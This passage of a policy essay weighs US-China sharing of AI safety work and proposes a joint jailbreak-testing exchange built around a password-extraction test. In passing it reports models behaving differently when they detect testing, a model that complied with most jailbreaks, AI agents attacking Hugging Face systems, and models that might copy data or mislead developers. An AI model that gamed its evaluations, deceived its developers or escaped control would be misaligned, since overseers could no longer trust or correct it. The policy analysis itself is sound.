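Verification means confirming a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. The authors rate it favourably because the two sides can limit it to facts that both already know. The authors compare it with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. An inspector in a data centre might still learn about its security systems, and a partner might design the tools so that it can fake compliance. Pakistani officials had a similar fear about American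 weapon locks. The authors suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as common definitions of an AI incident, thresholds at which a developer should hold a model back, and rules for protecting a model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which anyone needs to run the model). They score best because they mostly record what both sides already know, but for the same reason neither side learns much from them. Their main value is that both sides mean the same thing by "incident" or "unacceptable risk", which the planned incident channel badly needs.

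The framework covers the risks of sharing each area of research but not the benefits, which it leaves to later work. A government that used it alone would choose the safest subject even if sharing it did little good.

Bessent's proposal is also a borderline case under the framework, because a "best practice" for testing could be a protocol or part of an evaluation. A rule that testers must record the exact version of a model is a protocol, while the questions that get a model to misbehave are part of the evaluation. Christina Knight and Scott Singer make nearly the same distinction in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026). They want the two countries to discuss how to look for dangers without revealing the dangers they find.

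### Four candidates

The space record suggests four questions to ask about any subject. The table applies them to incident warnings, defences against misuse, evaluation methods, and techniques for understanding models or aligning them (getting them to behave as their developers intend).

| Candidate | Hazard both sides share | What each must reveal | Who gains in the race | Can each side check the other's part? |
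|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | An AI system that escapes control, or that its victim mistakes for a government attack | What happened, whether it is still going on, and what signs to look for | Almost nobody | Partly. The receiver can look for the signs but cannot tell what the sender left out |
| Defences against misuse | Criminals or terrorists who use either country's models | How a filter or screening system works, but not how the model does | Neither side by much | Yes, by attacking the defence |
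| Evaluation methods | A dangerous model that its own developer thinks is safe | How to run and score a test, and sometimes how to get the most out of a model | The country behind, if it learns how to get more out of its models | Yes for models that anyone can download, no for others |
| Understanding or aligning models | A model that acts against its developers' intentions | Often how a developer built and trained its model | The country behind, and possibly both | Scientists can repeat published work but cannot test claims about closed models |

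Incident warnings are the easiest to justify sharing. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, proposes starting with "selective sharing" of limited information, including cases that are already public. Officials could begin by rehearsing a warning about the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, working out who would have called whom and what the first message would have contained. Neither side would have to disclose anything new. But a rehearsal would not stop either side from leaving incidents out, as the Soviet Union did when it kept its 1961 chamber fire from the Americans.

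Defences against misuse come next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including filters that keep weapons-related text out of training data, faster repair of software flaws, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Screening especially needs both countries to take part, because a buyer rejected by an American supplier can try a Chinese one. Even the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which warns against trusting Beijing, says that both countries want to stop terrorists from building a biological weapon with AI.

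Some defences are risky to describe in detail. Anyone who knows exactly how a filter works can evade it more easily, and a report of a software flaw helps attackers until the flaw is fixed. Knight and Singer would allow discussion of tools that sit outside a model, such as content filters and limits on use, and rule out anything that requires access to the model's inner workings.

Whether an evaluation method is safe to share depends on how much detail goes with it. RAND, an American research organisation, points out in *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) that a test of a model's hacking skill could also be used to train that skill, so it favours talks about risk management and incident reporting. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests falling back on broader approaches to testing if technical exchanges seem too dangerous.

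Techniques for understanding or aligning models are the hardest to share, for much the same reason as warhead safety was. An expert can do little to fix a particular model without knowing how its developer made it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) also draws lessons for AI from Ding's findings on complex nuclear technologies.

Sharing alignment research could also bring the largest benefit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that joint safety research would make it more likely that whoever first deploys a superintelligent system knows how to align it. If that is right, a government that shares only the least risky subjects leaves out the most important one. Scientists already publish much of this work, so officials can at least protect their freedom to publish it while deciding whether to release more.

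### From proposal to first exchange

Of the candidates, evaluation methods need the most careful design, and Bessent has already raised them. A narrow place to start would be measuring how easily someone can jailbreak a model, or talk it out of its safeguards. Knight and Singer report American government tests of R1-0528, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. It gave harmful responses to standard jailbreaks 94 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for comparable American models. Anyone can download R1-0528, so an attacker in either country can use it.

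A first exchange could go like this:

1. **An American asks privately.** Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and Brookings have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI since October 2019 and published three reports on terminology. A participant could ask whether Chinese specialists would test one downloadable model by a common method. They could refuse without embarrassing anyone. If they were interested, the proposal would go to Bessent and He Lifeng, since Chan thinks Chinese specialists need approval from the top.
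2. **Each government names testers as well as diplomats.** Knight and Singer blame the failure of the 2024 Geneva meeting on a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats. The American testers could come from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Wolf Amendment does not cover. The Chinese testers could come from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which tested 18 models for seven kinds of danger in 2025. Together they would form a joint working group.
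3. **The group decides what to withhold.** It would share the number of attempts, the rules for choosing them, the definition of a failure and the settings of the model. Each side would keep its most effective jailbreaks and its results on unreleased models. The test itself could be harmless. Testers would give the model an invented password, tell it never to reveal it, and try to get it out.
4. **Security agencies read the draft.** NASA took the same step with the docking results. Here it would catch a method that reveals too much, and would give officials an answer for critics in Congress. The text would leave out chips and distillation.
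5. **Both laboratories test the same two models.** They would download one open model from each country and run the tests at home, in English and Chinese. They would send each other their results at an agreed hour, so that neither could adjust its figures after seeing the other's.
6. **The group compares the results.** If the laboratories disagreed by more than chance would allow, the specialists would look for the difference in their procedures.

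In the last step, the laboratories need to know how much their results could differ by chance. If a model's true failure rate is *p* and each laboratory makes *n* independent attempts, the two measured rates will differ by less than 1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) about 95 per cent of the time. For a model that fails 94 per cent of the time, this is about 7 percentage points with 100 attempts each and about 2 points with 1,000. If the laboratories made 1,000 attempts each and reported 94 and 85 per cent, they were almost certainly doing something different. Attempts that reuse the same wording are not independent, so the group would need to vary the wording or make more attempts.

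If the presidents approved a group at the G20 summit in mid-December, it could begin by mid-March 2027, following the same 90-day schedule as the 1971 space agreement.

As in the 1971 exchange of lunar soil, two laboratories would examine the same sample, and either could catch the other's errors. The exchange would also be roughly balanced, because the Americans have more experience with this kind of testing and the Chinese specialists would know better how people might coax a model in Chinese. Bucknall and colleagues single out testing in several languages as especially in need of international help.

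A model that passes the password test by keeping an invented secret may still explain how to make a poison. Developers could also train their models to pass the test, so each laboratory should write its own attempts to extract the password under the common rules. When the two sides later tested closed models, each would have to take the other's word for the results.

Some models also detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Casper and colleagues write that Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, found so much of this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it could not draw reliable conclusions about the model's alignment. At the event China Daily covered, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that this problem suits a technical exchange, and neither government would have to accept limits on its own AI first.

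### Why share anything with a rival?

Danger from AI crosses borders more easily than danger from a spacecraft did. A badly built Soyuz mostly threatened cosmonauts, but a Chinese model, or a criminal who has downloaded one, can harm Americans. According to *MAD problem*, Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, said in Washington in April, "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe." At a security conference in Munich in February, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, called for cooperation on catastrophic risks, according to *China, US Launch AI Dialogue*.

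RAND adds that cooperation in a crisis may depend on contacts made beforehand. It thinks earlier contact between experts helped the United States share the idea of permissive action links, which are locks on nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union, and that the lack of such contact got in the way with China and Pakistan. The space record supports this more firmly than the nuclear one does. The life scientists who were the first to meet again in 1987 had never stopped working together, whereas officials made the American locks public in a speech, which required no prior relationship.

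The United States can also learn from China. All three of the Chinese AI regulations that RAND examined require some form of incident reporting, which American officials are still working out how to do. The Carnegie Endowment adds that China requires companies to register and test models, and that a future advance in AI safety could as easily come from China. The case for learning from China is stronger for rules than for technical tests. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that the Shanghai laboratory's methods were coming to resemble American and British ones, but that other Chinese laboratories had not systematically adopted tests for dangerous capabilities.

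The former American officials Chow quoted make a more self-interested case. One of them, Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, said that without talks the United States would struggle to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". That argument may help persuade American sceptics, but it would give a Chinese official who read it a reason to stay away.

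### The case against, and the replies

**Safety methods can raise capability.** RAND, which favours some contact with China, gives several examples. RLHF can teach a model to follow Communist Party ideology as readily as any other values. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which especially help Chinese developers who cannot buy the best chips. Even a pure safety technique may encourage developers to move faster, just as better "seatbelts and brakes" may encourage a driver to speed up. A more reliable model is also more likely to be used in a weapon.

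The usual reply is that skilled Chinese researchers will find most of these techniques anyway. RAND accepts this but says that a lead of only a few months could still matter, particularly if progress speeds up. How much the Americans could lose depends on the size of their lead. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best downloadable models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted in China Daily, put the best Chinese models about 3 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October, compared with 15 per cent earlier in the year. A small lead is easier to lose through a careless exchange, but the Americans also have fewer secrets to give away. Whatever the size of the lead, the objection is much stronger against sharing alignment techniques than against sharing a warning or a scoring rule.

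A related objection is that the lead itself provides safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country well ahead could use part of its lead to make its systems safe. This works only if the leader chooses to do so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that the Trump administration would, and Bessent said in June that the "biggest risk" was China getting ahead (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

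**A rival can use the talks for other purposes.** The newsletter Force Distance Times (2024) predicted that Beijing would offer cooperation on safety in return for looser controls on American technology. The Council on Foreign Relations says Beijing sees dialogue as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. The Council proposes limiting the talks to safety and tightening export controls at the same time.

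Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Chinese observers suspect the reverse, that Washington seeks guardrails when its lead is small and turns to pressure when its lead is large. Each side therefore thinks the other wants to use safety to slow it down. Trump's rejection of global AI rules on the day Xi called for safety cooperation in Shenzhen fits the same pattern, as reported in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

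To answer both suspicions, MacCarthy and Schonander propose in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that export controls, open-source policy and access to American models stay off the agenda, so that neither side can ask for a concession on them in return for a safety measure. Xi's decision to go ahead with the Shenzhen meeting despite the new chip controls suggests that Beijing may accept this limit. Neither government can keep intelligence-gathering out of the talks, but each can choose whom to send, where to meet and what information to clear beforehand.

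**Neither side can verify the other's promises.** *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a government may refuse to limit its AI if it cannot be sure that its rival is doing the same. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the best technical methods of checking compliance do not yet exist, though they think inspecting data centres in person could often replace them. Neither government has offered to admit inspectors. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, wants outsiders to judge Beijing's promises by the safety failures they can observe.

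This is a strong argument against a treaty to pause AI development, since a country that paused while its rival carried on could lose badly. It applies much less to an exchange of test methods, because neither country would have to stop anything. If the Chinese testers sent poor results, the Americans would still have their own. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings event that arms control was the wrong model for now, partly because governments lack the data it would need. He suggested working on standards and guidelines instead.

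*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the two countries exchange the locations of major data centres and information about what their unreleased models can do, as groundwork for verifying limits later. But both sides would treat such information as intelligence about a rival, so it makes a poor first subject. Sharing it would also revive the fear that safety talks are a first step towards slowing one country down.

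### Where the comparison with space fails

The space record is a useful guide to how governments behave but a less reliable one to the technology, because AI techniques can be easier to copy than space hardware. A Soviet engineer who took apart NASA's transceiver would still have needed a factory to copy it. An AI technique can be a page of instructions, and a rival with enough computing power can try it the same day. If relations soured, the United States also could not take the technique back, as it could with equipment lent for one flight.

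NASA owned the spacecraft it discussed and could tell its contractors to cooperate. Private companies hold most of the important knowledge about AI. They compete with one another as well as with China, and they may be no more willing to show a method to another American company than to Beijing. Bessent can promise an exchange of test methods, but the most useful ones may belong to Anthropic or OpenAI. The 1975 flight offers no guidance on this, because no company in that project could refuse to share its work in order to protect its shareholders.

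A clean interface is also harder to find in AI. The docking teams could agree on a ring and leave the rest of each spacecraft alone, because engineers had built it from separate parts. Developers train most of a model's abilities and restraints into the same set of weights, so nobody can remove the safety part and share it separately. The nearest equivalent to a docking ring is the equipment around the model, such as filters, monitoring software and sandboxes, which are closed computer environments that limit what a model can reach. Knight and Singer's rule about external tools effectively puts the interface there, but it leaves out alignment, which depends on what happens inside the model.

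Accidents may also be harder to see than a falling satellite. A model that copies data or misleads its developers may leave no trace visible to outsiders, and its own developer may not notice. Governments then feel less of the pressure that outside monitoring put on Moscow. That pressure may return when a system attacks someone else's computers, as the OpenAI agents did at Hugging Face.

In other ways, cooperating on AI is easier than cooperating on space was. Soviet rocket engineers could not publish their work or meet foreigners without permission, while American and Chinese AI researchers work together more than those of any other two countries. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common home of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers and kept that position, though most of the American papers had no foreign co-author. Scientists from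 both countries sat on the steering committee for the Singapore document, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Huawei contributed to it. The document compares AI safety with aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but share safety information.

Chinese companies have also released the weights of many of their strongest models. American testers can run these models thousands of times, attack their safeguards and study their inner workings without Beijing's permission. American engineers could not inspect Soviet spacecraft this way, including the valve that killed the Soyuz 11 crew. But outsiders cannot learn from the weights what data a company trained on, what it found in its own tests, or anything about the models it keeps for itself. A company can also stop releasing weights at any time.
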